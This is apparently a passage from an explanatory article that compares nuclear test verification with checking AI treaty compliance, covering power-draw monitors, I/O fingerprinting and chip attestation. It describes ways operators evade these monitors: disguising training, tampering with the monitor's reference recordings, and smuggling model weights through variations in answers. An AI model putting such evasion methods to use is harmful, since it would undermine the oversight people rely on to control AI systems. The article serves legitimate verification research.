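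The method would bring foreign experts very close to a country's nuclear weapons, and Moscow had not accepted its routine use. In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva, and the two sides decided to test their measuring methods on real explosions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The Americans prepared 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes) of CORRTEX equipment for a flight to the Soviet test site. Scientists from both countries measured the first explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

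The White House declared CORRTEX effective and unintrusive the same day, in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988). The White House was hardly neutral, since CORRTEX was its preferred method. But the Soviet Union accepted on-site measurement. The treaty's verification rules provide for both seismic monitoring and methods like CORRTEX when a country plans a test above 50 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet Dec 2024*.

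Relations were already improving under Mikhail Gorbachev, so the progress can't be credited entirely to the experiment. But it let both sides watch a method being tested instead of arguing about whether it would work. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to talk to American physicists.

### Confirming a warhead without seeing inside it

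Confirming that an object is a real warhead poses nearly the same problem for an inspector as testing a private model. Engineers first tried electronic devices that measured the warhead but displayed only whether it had passed. These were hard to trust because the owner might have altered the electronics to pass a fake, and the inspector might have altered them to store the secret measurements.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a system that checks an object without recording secret information about it. It sends a beam of neutrons through the object, and the neutrons that get through make bubbles in a row of detectors. Before the inspection, the owner secretly preloads each detector with the number of bubbles that a genuine warhead would prevent from forming there. If the object is genuine,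 every detector ends up with the same total as if nothing had been in the beam (about 1,200 bubbles in the experiment), so the inspector learns only that the object matches.

The owner could cheat by preloading the detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the owner has to prepare a set of detectors for each of, say, ten objects, one of which is a reference warhead that the inspector believes to be genuine. The inspector then randomly assigns the sets to the objects. If the other nine objects are fakes, and the owner has prepared nine sets to match them and one to match the reference warhead, all the sets match only if the reference warhead gets its own set, which has a one in ten chance. If the measurement also misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the owner avoids detection with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. A second, independent round would cut that to under 4%.

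Philippe and colleagues tested the system on two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel rather than warheads. It confirmed an arrangement identical to the reference and could pick out significantly different ones. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated another method, which is sensitive to the isotopes in a warhead. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), the team's paper, notes that every such comparison depends on a genuine reference. Inspectors could choose a warhead from a missile in service as the reference, since a country is unlikely to arm itself with fakes.

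### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The nearest AI equivalent of a missile in service is a model that serves paying customers. Inspectors could ask a company to show that it tested the same file its customers use. They would have no deployed version to compare with an unreleased model, the kind of model that may worry them most.

A company can retrain an AI model the day after a test and copy it in minutes, whereas a warhead stays much the same for years. Forbidden training is also harder to detect from a distance than a large nuclear explosion, which shakes the ground far beyond the test site. From the outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

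The American and Soviet governments owned the bombs they exploded in 1988, but companies own most of the leading AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that participants at a Washington meeting in February 2026 stressed this difference and thought a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency might not suit AI.

### What researchers have built and measured

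Recent experiments suggest that a sensor outside a chip can often reveal what kind of work the chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe from a Shenzhen manufacturer around the power supply of one Nvidia H200. Using 930 five-second recordings, their software distinguished training from both answering questions and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways. The software detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even though it had not been trained on the one being tested. It missed the fourth, short bursts of light training hidden among ordinary answers, more often until they added a rule to detect the dip in power when a model updates. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

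*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that used recordings of only the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the model had only 168 million parameters, and the hidden training was not adapted to fool the monitor.

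The monitor also shares the warhead methods' weak point, the reference. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed every window of one kind of hidden training and still raised no alarm on permitted work, so an inspector would have noticed nothing wrong.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much work a chip has done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips that total energy use could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use numbers stored in fewer bits, which the chip processes faster. The 116% is a cautious upper bound, but they also found a way to hide at least 41%. With the strictest extra checks, including re-running the declared work,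 the bound fell to 5.9%. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that would still equal the output of nearly 6,000 chips.

This is consistent with the other experiments because they looked for patterns in rapid changes of current, while Kimpson and colleagues asked what an operator could hide from a meter that measures total energy.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) addresses missing records more directly, by proposing a device that would hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre so inspectors could later ask to see any of it. If inspectors checked 3,200 records at random, they would have a 96% chance of finding a problem that affects 0.1% of all records. Simple optical splitters would copy the signals so each country could check them on its own equipment, without having to trust the other's processors.

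So far the device exists only as a design and a software simulation. It would do little about hidden work that never leaves the building, and guards would have to make sure no other connection existed. An operator could also hide information in tiny variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, an operator could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a cluster of 200,000 chips this way in under three days.

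Schnabl and colleagues have a working prototype of attestation, but it ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter model on an ordinary processor. It produced fewer than two tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The researchers expect a version for suitable AI chips to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use.

Cost is therefore a smaller problem than trust. The prototype relies on Amazon's hardware, and Beijing would have little reason to trust what that hardware reports about an American model. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique can protect a chip from tampering during design and manufacture. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaties were the least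 mature. It cites one estimate that a meter inside the chip to count its calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to get into enough data centres.

Baker and colleagues list methods that need little new technology, such as whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. These methods could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to hide something.

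### What the two countries could develop together

| Part | Joint work in public | Where chip controls matter |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for commitments and random draws | Easy | Hardly at all |
| Software for re-running a model | Easy with open-weight models | Little, if each team uses chips it already has |
| Power sensors | Easy, including shared recordings | Little, for the same reason |
| Network devices | Possible for the design and a small prototype | Some advanced components may need a licence |
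| Security features inside AI chips | Limited to general methods | Severely, because chip designs are controlled |
| A shared secure computer for private models | Possible for the procedures | Severely, unless older chips are enough |

Power sensors are a good first subject for joint research because Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings and the equipment is ordinary. Kimpson's method also suits rivals who can't buy each other's chips, because inspectors record permitted work on the operator's own hardware. If a classifier were trained on examples from the inspectors' chips instead, it would also have to work on the operator's chips.

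Getting both sides to trust the same chip is much harder. To rule out a hidden flaw in an American chip, Chinese engineers would have to examine it so closely that they might learn controlled details of its design. Revealing those details could count as a deemed export under American law. Chinese companies would have similar worries about their own chips.

One way round this is to use older, slower chips that need no licence. Each side could pick some at random from a batch and take them apart, much as the warhead inspectors would take home spare detectors to test. A small cluster could re-run 60 records. The drawback is that inspectors would have to tolerate rounding differences between chips, and a cheat could hide information in those differences.

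Chinese and Western researchers have begun to write about such checks together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines what the two countries could learn from past cooperation. American and Chinese teams do not appear to have tested a verification device together.

They could do so with a small version of the 1988 experiment. Each country would provide one server running an open-weight model, and the hosts would secretly run training at random times. Both teams would try to detect the training with their own sensors, then compare their results with the hosts' records and publish everything, including the misses. Each team should then design its own ways to disguise the training, a test that Kimpson's monitor has not yet faced. Good results would justify a larger trial, but not a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About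 AI Development* (2025) assumes a government might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks, far more than two university teams could spend trying to fool each other.
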